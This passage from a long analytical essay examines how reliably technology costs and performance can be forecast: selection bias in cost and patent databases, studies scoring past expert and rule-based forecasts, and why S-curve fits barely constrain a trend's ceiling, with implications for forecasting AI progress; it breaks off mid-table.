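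Solar module prices in Europe have fallen faster than the extrapolation predicted, by about 15% a year instead of 10%. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* also reports a 75% fall in the global average price since 2017, which would have taken about 14 years at the old rate. But the model gave a price this low or lower about a one in six chance. Among 53 technologies with unbiased forecasts, eight or nine should do at least this well, so even solar, the most famous example of a technology beating its forecast, is compatible with an unbiased rule.

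Some of the lead may also be temporary, because a price below what manufacturers can sustain overstates how much the technology has improved. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* attributes much of the recent fall to Chinese manufacturers undercutting one another. The Chinese industry association has since announced plans to cut production. Module prices fell steeply between 2022 and 2025, held roughly steady into early 2026, and rose for every type in Europe that October.

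Solar electricity cost somewhat more in 2025 than extrapolation implied. Nagy and colleagues had forecast that power from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, which implies about 3.5 cents in 2025. They put the cost for large solar plants at two-thirds of the home cost, or about 2.3 cents. PV Tech gives the worldwide figure for 2025 as 4.4 cents, from the International Renewable Energy Agency. Even if inflation accounts for a third of that, the remaining 2.9 cents is about a quarter above the extrapolated cost, though well within the extrapolation's margin of error. Farmer and Lafond had pointed out that modules are only part of the cost of solar power, and that the other parts had been getting cheaper more slowly.

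## Which technologies the databases leave out

In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, extrapolated costs showed no clear upward or downward bias for about a decade, but the technologies were not a random sample. Most of the series came from the Performance Curve Database, whose compilers accepted anything that met a few minimum requirements. Successful technologies are much more likely to meet those requirements, even though none of the requirements is about success.

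### How a technology gets into the Performance Curve Database

A technology can enter the databases only if someone has published its costs. Nagy and colleagues searched research articles, government reports and market research. They didn't choose technologies by outcome, but the people who published the figures may have. According to Lafond and colleagues, the database comes from published experience curves, which plot a product's cost against the total number made. A researcher who wants to demonstrate such a curve has a reason to pick a product whose cost fell. Early studies suggested that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, and Lafond and colleagues think those examples almost certainly reflect a biased sample.

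The unit also has to stay comparable over time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the example of Ford's Model T, which got steadily cheaper until Ford replaced it with better, more expensive cars. A series for the Model T ends before that rise in price, while a series for all Ford cars would mix changes in the cost of making a car with changes in its quality. Farmer and Lafond kept some products with this problem, such as television sets, because otherwise they would have had little data left. For televisions, the error probably makes progress look too slow, because the fall in price doesn't reflect the improvement in quality.

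Requiring ten unbroken years of data creates survivorship bias, because a product discontinued after six years can never qualify, however fast its cost was falling. (Five of the 66 series that Farmer and Lafond used are only eight or nine years long.) Lafond and colleagues also needed production to be growing, because of how they estimated production from before the data began, so they left out electric ranges. They also left out DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the collection, because they lacked production figures for it.

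Of the 66 technologies, 43 are in the chemical group, which includes metals such as aluminum. Many of these series come from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end by that year. Manufacturers make many of the products, such as ethylene and benzene, from oil or gas, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled between late 1973 and early 1974. These series therefore include years of falling chemical costs but end just before a shock that could have broken the trend. The consultants couldn't have foreseen the shock, but a hindcast can't detect a break that happens after the data end.

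### The thirteen technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped

Farmer and Lafond wanted to keep only technologies that were improving, so they tested whether each one's drift was below zero at the 10% significance level and dropped the 13 that failed.

| Group | Series | Dropped | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and metals | 43 | 4 | carbon disulfide, hydrofluoric acid, sodium hydrosulfite, magnesium |
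| Energy | 10 | 6 | nuclear electricity, crude oil, gasoline, gas-fired power, onshore gas pipelines, Brazilian ethanol |
| Food | 4 | 2 | refined cane sugar, US corn |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 1 | gas ranges |
| Computer and electronic hardware | 4 | 0 | |
| DNA sequencing | 1 | 0 | |

Of the technologies left out, only nuclear electricity had clearly become more expensive. Brazilian ethanol had become about 5% cheaper a year, faster than more than a dozen technologies that were kept, but its cost varied so much that the fall could have been chance. Milk became only 2% cheaper a year but passed the test easily because its cost fell steadily for 79 years. The test therefore favors steady trends and long records as well as fast improvement.

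Restricting the study to improving technologies makes sense for anyone interested in AI, which is also improving. But Farmer and Lafond tested for improvement over each whole series, including the years their forecasts treated as unknown. A forecaster in 1980 could have used only cost data up to 1980 to decide which technologies were improving.

Suppose a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year for ten years and then climbs back at the same rate for the next ten. The final cost will be about seven times what a forecaster would predict by extending the trend at the halfway point. But the average change over all twenty years is zero, so the technology fails the test and the bad forecast is left out of the results.

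The test also removes technologies whose costs rose first and fell later, so it doesn't automatically push the average error in one direction. But it can still hide a problem that a real forecaster would face. If there were 1,000 technologies whose costs had no trend and moved up or down at random by about 10% a year, about 100 of them would pass the test by luck over twenty years. Their costs would be as likely to have fallen in the first decade as in the second, so hindcasts on these 100 would not be biased in either direction on average. A forecaster at the ten-year mark would also find about 100 technologies that seemed to be improving, by about 5% a year on average. In that group, costs would on average stop falling immediately and would tend to end up above the forecasts.

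Using the whole series therefore makes trends look more reliable than a forecaster would have found them at the time. The effect is probably much smaller in the real data than in this example, because all but three of the 53 remaining technologies would also have passed at the stricter 5% level. Still, going by their lengths, the dropped series would have added about 1,650 hindcasts of up to 20 years to the 6,391 that Farmer and Lafond used. Not all of these would have counted against extrapolation, since nuclear costs, for example, kept to their rising trend.

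### Whether more data cancel the bias

Nagy and colleagues hoped that including many independent series would make any biases "random rather than systematic". Lafond and colleagues, who used mostly the same series, wrote that the data probably have "a strong sample bias" and are not a representative sample of technologies.

Nagy and colleagues' argument is reasonable for measurement errors, which were their subject. If 62 series each contain an independent error of similar size, averaging them shrinks the error by a factor of about eight, but it does not reduce an error that all the series share. If researchers mostly publish the costs of products that succeeded, a database with ten times as many published series will have the same bias.

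Farmer and Lafond tested how much their results depended on the choice of technologies by repeating the analysis on 10,000 random subsets, each containing 26 of the 53 technologies. Forecast errors grew with the horizon in much the same way each time, which is good evidence that a few odd technologies weren't responsible for the result. But every subset came from the same 53, so the test can't show what the 13 technologies already excluded would have added, let alone products whose costs nobody published. The test also measured only the size of the errors, not their direction. Removing all 39 remaining chemicals would have been a harder test, because a random subset will usually contain about 19 of them.

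### Where the famous cases sit

The five fast technologies, from transistors to DNA sequencing, are still the only ones with a drift steeper than −0.3 when the 13 dropped series are put back. Solar modules are far behind at −0.10, about the same as acrylic fiber, polypropylene and titanium sponge (a raw form of the metal). Nobody cites acrylic fiber in arguments about AI, but its series covers only 13 years, while solar modules kept up their rate for more than thirty. Solar power stands out much less for its speed than for how long it kept improving and how badly official forecasters misjudged it.

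About half of the 66 technologies in the list improved by between 5% and 12% a year, and none by between 12% and 36%. A second collection, from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggests that this gap exists only because of which technologies are in the database. If so, the gap is not evidence that technologies come in two kinds, ordinary ones and a few electronic or genetic ones that improve much faster.

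### The MIT group's measurements

MIT News reported in 2015 that the engineer Christopher Magee had noticed many things improving more slowly than computer chips and began looking for ways to measure them. His group mostly tracks performance, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram, sometimes divided by cost. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists 30 *domains*, each a set of devices that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. Eleven of the 30, including camera sensors, fuel cells and optical disks, improved at rates that fall inside the gap in the cost data.

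None of the 30 domains is a bulk chemical. The slowest is hybrid corn, at 1.2% a year, and the fastest is optical communication, at 65%. Corn was added later. In *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) estimated its rate from seed patents and field tests, and got between 1.2% and 2.4% depending on the source.

The two collections show similar rates of improvement for solar power but not for DNA sequencing. In Farmer and Lafond's data, which run from 2001 to 2013, the cost of sequencing more than halved each year on average. The MIT series runs from 1970 to 2004 and shows an improvement of 29% a year. Each figure could be right for its own period, but a writer who wanted an example of explosive progress would choose Farmer and Lafond's.

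Aircraft, the favorite example of people who expect AI to stall, improve steadily in the MIT data. The group multiplied the number of passengers a plane carries by its speed, and found that the result grew 12% a year, an almost perfect exponential. But the series runs from 1926 to 1975, ending a year before the last airspeed record. If that growth had continued for another fifty years, airliners would now be several hundred times better on this measure than in 1975. The series for superconductors and chip-printing equipment also end early, in 1995 and 1986.

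A stalled technology could also seem to be still improving because the group fits its rates only to record-breaking points. A technology that stops improving sets no new records, so it adds no more points to the fit. Suppose performance grows by 10% a year for twenty years and then stays flat for twenty. A line through all forty years gives an average rate of 5%, but a line through the records gives 10%. Fitting to records is a reasonable way to measure how fast the best available device improved while it was improving, but a poor way to measure how often improvement stops.

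Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, reported that an exponential curve fitted the data well in all 28 domains they had at the time. They also used good fit as one criterion for high-quality data, so a technology that grew quickly and then stopped could be mistaken for one with bad data.

Plateaus aren't hard to find in ordinary performance data if someone looks for them. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) shows eleven series with 18 plateaus and 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average. AI Impacts gathered the list to illustrate stopping and identified the plateaus by eye, so the list doesn't show how common plateaus are.

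Benson and Magee (2015), of the MIT group, asked in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* whether their 28 domains had "significant selection bias" and said they couldn't fully answer. They split the domains into random halves, a check with the same limits as Farmer and Lafond's. They also suggested a "Darwinian" reason to expect bias. If many technologies are under development, people will probably continue only with those that improve faster than existing ones, and these are the ones that inventors patent and researchers study.

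### Rates estimated from patents

The 30 measured domains account for less than 15% of US patents. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to cover most of the rest. Every patent they used belongs to at least one class in a US classification system and one in an international system. They paired each US class with each international class and treated the patents in both as a domain if there were at least 100 of them and more than chance would produce. The resulting 1,757 domains contain 97% of the 5.1 million patents in their data, which were granted between 1976 and 2015.

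They then estimated each domain's rate of improvement from its patents' *centrality*, which measures how often a patent lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Fast-improving technologies tend to have more central patents. The formula is

*K* = *e*<sup>6.217*X* − 4.974</sup> × *e*<sup>*σ*²/2</sup>

where *K* is the yearly rate of improvement, *X* is the average centrality on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second factor corrects for converting back from logarithms. Raising *X* by 0.1 multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9.

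The estimates average 19% a year and range from 1.9%, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to 229%, for network management software. Only 201 domains, or 11%, improve faster than the 36.5% a year that the group uses for computer chips.

| Collection | Technologies | Faster than 12.5% a year | Faster than 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond's cost series | 66 | 8% | 8% |
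| MIT domains, measured | 30 | 60% | 40% |
| MIT domains, estimated from patents | 1,757 | under 40% | 17% |
| The 50 largest of those 1,757 | 50 | 76% | 46% |

If the patent estimates are roughly right, fast technologies are more than twice as common among the 30 measured domains as among all domains. Magee looked for technologies that improve more slowly than chips but apparently still ended up with a disproportionate number of fast ones, perhaps because people keep better records of technologies that are changing quickly.

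The last two rows differ only in how much weight each technology gets. Singh and colleagues' overall figures give candles, with 124 patents, the same weight as semiconductor devices, with 233,828. Counting each domain once might suit someone asking how a typical technology develops, but someone asking what happens to heavily researched technologies, which now include AI, should give more weight to domains with many patents.

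The reliability of the estimates depends mostly on the 30 measured domains, because Singh and colleagues fitted the formula to them. In those domains, centrality correlates at 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate. Triulzi and Magee list results from an earlier version of the method, which came within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 domains. It was far off for some of the others, estimating 102% a year for electronic computation, against a measured 33%, and 4.8% for hybrid corn, against 1.2%. It also overestimated the rates of all six of the slowest domains, so slow technologies may be even more common than the patent figures indicate.

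The estimates for software are the least certain. The 20 fastest domains all involve software, with estimated rates of 142% or more, but the fastest rate the group has measured is 65%. Singh and colleagues note that people have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over the long term. They are somewhat reassured that their rates have a similar distribution to those of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. This is weak support, because Farmer and Lafond had already removed technologies that showed no clear improvement.

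Patents have an important advantage over cost records because a patent stays on file after everyone has abandoned the invention. Singh and colleagues lose some of this advantage by discarding 11,385 overlaps with fewer than 100 patents each. Many of those are probably clerical accidents, but some may be technologies that people gave up on early.

A more basic limitation is that the formula can't identify a technology that has stopped improving. It is an exponential, which is always above zero, so it would give a small positive rate even to a domain with the least central patents possible. It also gives each domain a single rate for the whole forty years. The patent estimates can therefore help in judging how unusual fast improvement is, but not how long it lasts.

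### What a better record would need

A better record would start from a list of technologies drawn up before the outcomes were known. Patent classes could supply one, with a change to the MIT group's procedure. Singh and colleagues used the patent office's latest classification because they wanted to describe current technology. But officials revise the classes as technologies grow or fade, so a historical study should use the classes as they stood in, say, 1980. Researchers could draw a random sample of those classes and decide in advance how to measure each technology, how to treat changes in quality and when to stop collecting data.

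Researchers would also need a rule for abandoned technologies. In Triulzi and Magee's data, incandescent lighting improved by 4.5% a year up to 1990 and LEDs by 36% a year up to 2009. If the technology under study is the incandescent bulb, its trend ended when people stopped buying the bulbs, but if it is the amount of light a dollar buys, LEDs continued the trend and probably sped it up. Either definition is defensible, but a researcher who chooses one after seeing the results can present the same history as a plateau or a success.

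Some technologies on the list would have no usable records, and the researchers would have to report them instead of replacing them with better-documented ones. Suppose they sample 100 technologies and find data for 70, of which 50 kept improving for another decade. The true share for the sample is then between 50% and 80%, depending on what happened to the other 30. That range is wide, but it accounts for the missing data. Dividing 50 by 70 gives about 71%, but this assumes that the missing technologies kept improving as often as the others.

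An easier option is to update the existing series. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) still ends in 2013. Farmer and Lafond fixed their list without knowing what would happen after that, so later costs for all 66 technologies, including the 13 they dropped, would provide a test in which nobody could have chosen the technologies for their results. The comparison of their solar forecast with 2026 prices covers only one of the 66. The chemicals would be the hardest to update, because for many of them someone would have to find the costs for every year since 1972.

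## Whether people's technology forecasts err in one direction

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts tested a fixed rule that used only past costs. People who forecast technology can also use what they know about laboratories, budgets and laws, and their hopes or their employers' interests may influence them. Their forecasts can therefore be biased even if the rule's are not. Clauser and the readers of AI Snake Oil accused people, not rules, of underestimating progress.

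### Forecasts of when something would happen

The US Defense Department commissioned one of the largest counts. Analysts at the Tauri Group (later Bryce) took technology forecasts from published documents and checked whether and when each predicted event had happened. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported on the first round, which covered about 300 forecasts, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it.

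Fye and colleagues also looked at nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only two, method and time horizon, made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at picking events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but the team couldn't explain why from its data.

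Farmer and Lafond's model may help explain why forecasts about computers have smaller errors, but not the direction of those errors. With a drift of −0.50, a technology's price takes less than four years to fall by a factor of 6, its typical ten-year forecast error. With a drift of −0.05, the typical error is only a factor of 1.3, but the price takes about five years to fall that far. Forecasts of when a price will become affordable should therefore be more accurate for the faster-improving technology, even though its price is harder to predict.

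In its larger second round, in 2012, the Tauri Group extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing, though Muehlhauser doesn't find the group's model of a random guess convincing.

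Muehlhauser later commissioned a follow-up from the same firm. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) took 769 forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered technology, population, the economy and energy. A forecast generally counted as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. If someone in 1990 predicted an event for 2000, it had to happen between 1997 and 2003. The team could check 435 forecasts, and about 35% were right. Among technology forecasts, 47 of 128 (37%) were right. Across all subjects, the forecasts were again equally likely to be too early or too late.

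The 30% rule allows larger errors for more distant predictions, so a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years and still count as right. That may be why accuracy didn't fall for longer-range forecasts in the follow-up. Forecasters were right 34% of the time at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that.

Mullins's results by method seem to favor trend extrapolation over expert judgment by three to one. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

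| Method | Checked | Right | Where the forecasts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | mostly the UN on city and rural populations (40) and NASA on space (28) |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | NASA on space technology |
| Models | 109 | 38% | five documents, mostly on the world economy, population and resources |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | four documents, including Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* |
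| Expert panels | 61 | 16% | almost all from a RAND study of 1964 |

Half of the trend forecasts were about population, which changes slowly. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single study, whose subjects ranged from automation to weapons. The gap between the two sets of forecasts could easily come from this difference in subjects. NASA also had some influence over whether its own forecasts about space came true.

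The even split between early and late also omits events that haven't happened, because Mullins defines the timing error as the year an event happened minus the year predicted for it. Suppose that of 100 forecasts whose dates have passed, 30 of the events came early, 30 came late, and 40 still haven't happened. The timing errors would split evenly, but 70 of the 100 forecasts would have been too optimistic. Fye and colleagues' result may have the same gap, because they also compared how long events took with how long people had expected.

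An equal number of early and late errors can also hide a difference in size. A ten-year forecast can be at most ten years too pessimistic, because the event can't happen before someone predicts it, but it can be too optimistic by any number of years. (RAND's experts came close to breaking even this limit. In 1964 they predicted that the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Mullins's researchers assumed that they had probably misread the forecast.)

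### Lists of coming technologies

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to grade the forecasts. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) explains that eight judges rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defense.

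A forecast that lists innovations expected by a single deadline can be wrong only about those that have not arrived by then. An innovation that arrived in 1970 and one that arrived in 1999 both count as hits, and one that arrived in 2005 counts as a miss. Albright's panel could therefore find that Kahn and Wiener had been too optimistic about an innovation, but never that they had been too pessimistic.

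The list does show overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading, that they only meant most of the innovations had a good chance. He thought this less plausible because their next list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, allowed odds of up to five to one in favor (83%), so the main hundred should have been more likely than that.

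Some of this overconfidence may come from choosing ideas for a list. People who pick the 100 most promising ideas will tend to pick those whose chances they have overrated, as governments do when they build the projects that look best on paper. A list of likely breakthroughs is therefore a poor sample of what its compilers believed about technology in general.

Computers and communication again stood out. Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts in that field were right, compared with no more than half in any of the other eight. He suggested that steady trends such as Moore's law may have made the field more predictable. That fits the arithmetic above, though the samples are small, since 100 forecasts over nine fields average about eleven per field. AI belongs to the field where forecasters did best, but it is unclear how much of their success carries over. In 1967, cheap communication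 and business computers extended things people already had, while many of today's arguments about AI concern abilities no machine has yet shown.

Funk (2017) scored a shorter-range list by a much harsher standard in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. Each year, MIT's magazine *Technology Review* names ten technologies that it expects to have a profound effect on the economy and daily life. Funk took the 40 it chose in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 and looked up their sales, mostly for 2015. Only four had passed $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million, and he excluded seven because their names were too vague or broad to match with a market.

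Funk also listed eight technologies that the magazine had never chosen and that had passed $10 billion by 2015, including smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion) and tablets ($60 billion). In his account, the editors overrated technologies that come out of university science and overlooked products made possible by better chips and internet connections. They therefore erred in both directions, since they were too optimistic about most of their picks and missed much of what succeeded.

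The evidence that the magazine missed successful technologies is weaker than the evidence of errors among those it listed. Funk scored every listed technology for which he found data, but he found the eight omissions by searching the business press for successes, so he chose them by their outcome. The magazine also had room for only ten names a year, so leaving out tablets wasn't a prediction that they would fail.

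Funk's comparison with Kahn and Wiener is unfair to the magazine because the two success rates measure different things. The magazine's rate is 10% and theirs is more than 40%, but Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had arrived, while Funk asked whether it had become a $10 billion business within 10 to 14 years. The cutoff also matters, since Funk put natural language processing, a pick from 2001, at between $1 billion and $5 billion, and that field later produced chatbots. He dropped "universal translation" and "Bayesian machine learning" as too vague. Funk replies to this kind of objection that a forecast needing more than 10 or 15 years to come true is of little use to most people. That is reasonable for investors but less so for anyone asking how far a technology will eventually go.

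### Experts and rules on the same energy technologies

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested experts and rules on the same technologies, which Mullins's comparison of methods did not do. The expert forecasts came from elicitations (structured surveys of specialists), and the rules were four versions of Wright's law and Moore's law. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which make hydrogen from water. The team made forecasts from various starting years, no more than ten years back, and compared them with actual costs in 2019.

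CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* found that median forecasts from both experts and rules were higher than the actual costs for five of the six technologies, which means both underestimated progress in those five. The rules' medians were closer to the actual cost than the experts' for five of the six. The rules' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten, also contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. Some of the expert forecasts did include the actual cost, and the team warned against concluding from so few technologies that rules are generally better.

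One common explanation for the experts' errors is fear of embarrassment. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast. This fear may be why the experts did worse than the rules. It can't explain why the rules erred in the same direction, because fear of ridicule doesn't affect a formula's output.

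Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in Moore's law across 53 technologies over similar periods. Meng and colleagues most likely got a different result because they studied different technologies and years. They suggest that policies and social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. When many governments subsidize clean energy at once, manufacturers of solar modules and wind turbines both expand, and their costs can fall together. A surge in one sector has much less effect on the overall result in a broad collection that also includes acrylic fiber, milk and memory chips.

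The end year also matters. Every comparison ended in 2019, so a good decade for clean energy affected all of them. Solar electricity had been getting more expensive for several years before 2009, so a similar study that ended that year might have found that forecasts were too optimistic.

Five misses out of six is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If each technology were equally likely to end up above or below its median forecast, and all six were independent, at least five would come out cheaper than forecast about 11% of the time. But two are forms of wind power and two are electrolysis cells, so the six are not independent. If each pair moves together, there are effectively four cases, and at least three would come out cheaper about 31% of the time. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the study's authors, also cautioned that the work covered "a particular period of time" and "correlated energy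 technologies".

Counting AI forecasts requires the same care. If forecasts for ten different AI benchmarks all prove too low in the same two years, a single surge in chip spending could have caused all ten errors.

Forecasts of clean energy costs have repeatedly been too pessimistic. *Clean technology cost projections*, a paper from October 2025, reports that recent studies still find this in many forecasts, especially those for solar power and batteries. But these two are among the technologies that people study most closely, because their costs fell so far.

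Experts may be more useful if they are asked to describe a technology rather than forecast its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customizing. Researchers then use the records of similar technologies to convert the ratings into a rate of improvement. When the method's developers tried it on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The costs of those technologies were already known, so the method still needs a test on future costs.

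### Which forecasts people make, check and remember

A review of predictions about cultured meat found that most had been too optimistic. Anders Sandberg, who studies long-range forecasting, then suggested another possible distortion, a publication bias in which pessimists make no predictions. People who think a technology is impossible or irrelevant don't answer surveys about it, and those who expect it to take a very long time may be too unsure to name a date.

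Suppose ten experts expect a technology within twenty years and ten others think it will take much longer. If eight of the optimists publish a date and only two of the pessimists do, 80% of the published forecasts will be optimistic. If the technology doesn't arrive within twenty years, people will conclude that 80% of experts were wrong, when only half were.

Some surveys introduce this selection through the questions they ask. According to the National Research Council, the 1964 RAND study asked participants to list scientific breakthroughs that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Experts who thought few breakthroughs were feasible therefore had fewer to list. Companies have a separate reason to give optimistic dates, since a hopeful date helps a firm raise money for a new technology more than a cautious one does.

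Pessimists who stay silent make forecasters as a group look more optimistic than they were. Events that never happen have the opposite effect, because they have no timing error and so the forecasts that were too optimistic about them go uncounted. The even split that Fye and colleagues found could therefore reflect two distortions that cancel, or one distortion could be much larger than the other. Neither their study nor Mullins's measured how many experts had stayed silent.

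More forecasts drop out because their wording is vague. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast from Mullins's data that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A reader could call it false because no machine of 2000 had general intelligence, or true because a computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. Albright's judges disagreed most about loosely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit.

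After listing forecasts, analysts dropped far more for missing evidence than for vagueness. In Mullins's study, the team rejected only 8 of 769 forecasts for their wording but left 326 unchecked because it ran out of time or couldn't find good enough evidence. In the 2012 round, the analysts rejected 187 and didn't verify another 1,037.

The unchecked forecasts may well include a higher share of failures than the checked ones. A product that nobody built leaves much less evidence than a successful one, which has sales figures and news stories. When Funk found no market data for a technology, he chose the interpretation kinder to the forecast, that the technology's name was too broad rather than that its market was zero. This makes little difference to his result, since four successes are 12% of the 33 technologies he scored and 10% of all 40.

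Most forecasts are never scored. *Past speculations of the future*, a review of how people forecast new health technologies, found that consulting experts was the main method and often the only one, but the reviewers had not yet examined whether the experts were right. Muehlhauser found that the people who produced or paid for even the best-known long-range studies apparently never followed up on them.

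People then remember only some of the forecasts that remain. Failed dismissals are easier to retell than failed promises because a dismissal like Rutherford's fails on a particular day, when somebody does the thing he called impossible. A promise usually fails gradually, as Kahn and Wiener's forecast about hibernation did. A few failed promises, such as electricity "too cheap to meter", are just as famous as the failed dismissals.

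### Whether a run of underestimates tends to continue

To learn what to expect from a forecaster who has just been too low several times in a row, researchers would need repeated forecasts of the same quantities by the same people or institutions, rather than counts of separate forecasts. They would also need to follow every run of underestimates until it ended.

Meng and colleagues come closest, because their forecasts for each technology start from several different years. But all the forecasts end in 2019, so each technology supplies only one outcome. Researchers also surveyed wind energy experts in 2015 and again in 2020. Costs fell much faster than the experts had predicted in 2015, and in the 2020 survey the costs they expected for 2050 were about half as high as before. It will take years to see whether they corrected too little or too much.

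Official energy outlooks are a more promising source, because agencies forecast the same quantities repeatedly. The International Energy Agency's long run of solar underestimates comes from one such outlook. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews long-term energy forecasts for the United States. According to New Space Economy's summary of the review, forecasters between 1950 and 1980 often underestimated surprises that their models left out, such as how much more efficiently people would use energy after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. A forecaster who misses such savings will predict too much energy use, and may keep doing so until the model includes them.

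Outlooks of this kind cover only energy. Scoring all of them would not show how often such runs occur in computing or medicine, or whether they last as long there.

Repeated forecasts also need careful counting, because several misses may amount to one mistake. Suppose an agency publishes a ten-year forecast every year from 2005 to 2014, and all ten prove too low. The first comes due in 2015, after the agency has published the other nine. The agency could have noticed that the early years were going wrong, but it had no finished forecast to learn from, so no one could yet be sure it was repeating a mistake.

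With a proper collection of forecasts, one could estimate how many forecasters have a lasting bias. Suppose 90 forecasters in 100 are equally likely to be too high or too low, and the other ten underestimate progress nine times out of ten. Among those who have been too low three times running, about 66% will be too low again. If only one forecaster in 100 has the bias, the figure is 52%. Someone who has watched three AI forecasts in a row come out too low would need to know which share of biased forecasters is nearer the truth before judging whether a fourth will be too low, and neither the Tauri Group's counts nor the energy studies include that share for technologies in general.

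## Whether the end of a trend can be seen in advance

Forecasters often try to predict when a trend will end from the trend's own data, usually by fitting an S-curve and reading off the level at which it flattens. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and found that such growth curves were still among the most popular tools. A forecaster who distrusts fitted curves can instead use Lindy's law, which relies only on the trend's age.

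### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

The simplest S-curve is the logistic, which Pierre-François Verhulst introduced in 1838 to describe population growth:

*Y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + *e*<sup>−*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the initial growth rate, and *t*<sub>0</sub> is the time of the inflection point, when *Y* reaches half of *L*. Long before *t*<sub>0</sub>, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the curve is almost exactly *Le*<sup>*k*(*t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>, which is exponential growth. A high ceiling with a late inflection point can produce the same early curve as a low ceiling with an early one, because *L* and *t*<sub>0</sub> affect it only through the product *Le*<sup>−*kt*<sub>0</sub></sup>.

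A logistic curve falls below its own early exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached, so at 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential. The table compares three curves that start from the same exponential, which grows by about 35% a year.

| Ceiling | Now | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 5,100 | 9,600 |
| 20,000 | 513 | 6,900 | 18,300 |
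| 100,000 | 524 | 9,600 | 68,000 |

The three curves have ceilings that differ by a factor of ten, but their current values differ by less than 5%. If the yearly figures scatter by 10% around the true curve, no fitting method can reliably identify which of the three is correct.

### Fitted ceilings that come out too low

This makes large errors unavoidable, but it doesn't show whether they are overestimates or underestimates. In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) investigated that with simulated data, for which the true ceiling is known. The simulated technology followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 and an initial growth rate of 0.3 a year, plus random noise of about 10% while the curve was still low. Wagenvoort gave the fitting methods 50 yearly observations, ending at a stage between 1% and 95% of the ceiling, and repeated this 10,000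 times at each stage.

One fitting method applies the transformation −log(*L*/*Y* − 1), which turns a logistic curve into a straight line, and searches for the ceiling *L* that gives the best linear fit. It had an advantage here because the simulated noise had exactly the form it assumes. The other method, non-linear least squares, minimizes squared errors in *Y* itself. It is the usual choice, and the Wharton team used it on METR's time horizons. The table shows the results when the technology had reached 5% of its ceiling.

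| Method | Median fitted ceiling, as a multiple of the true one | Middle half of the fits |
|---|---|---|
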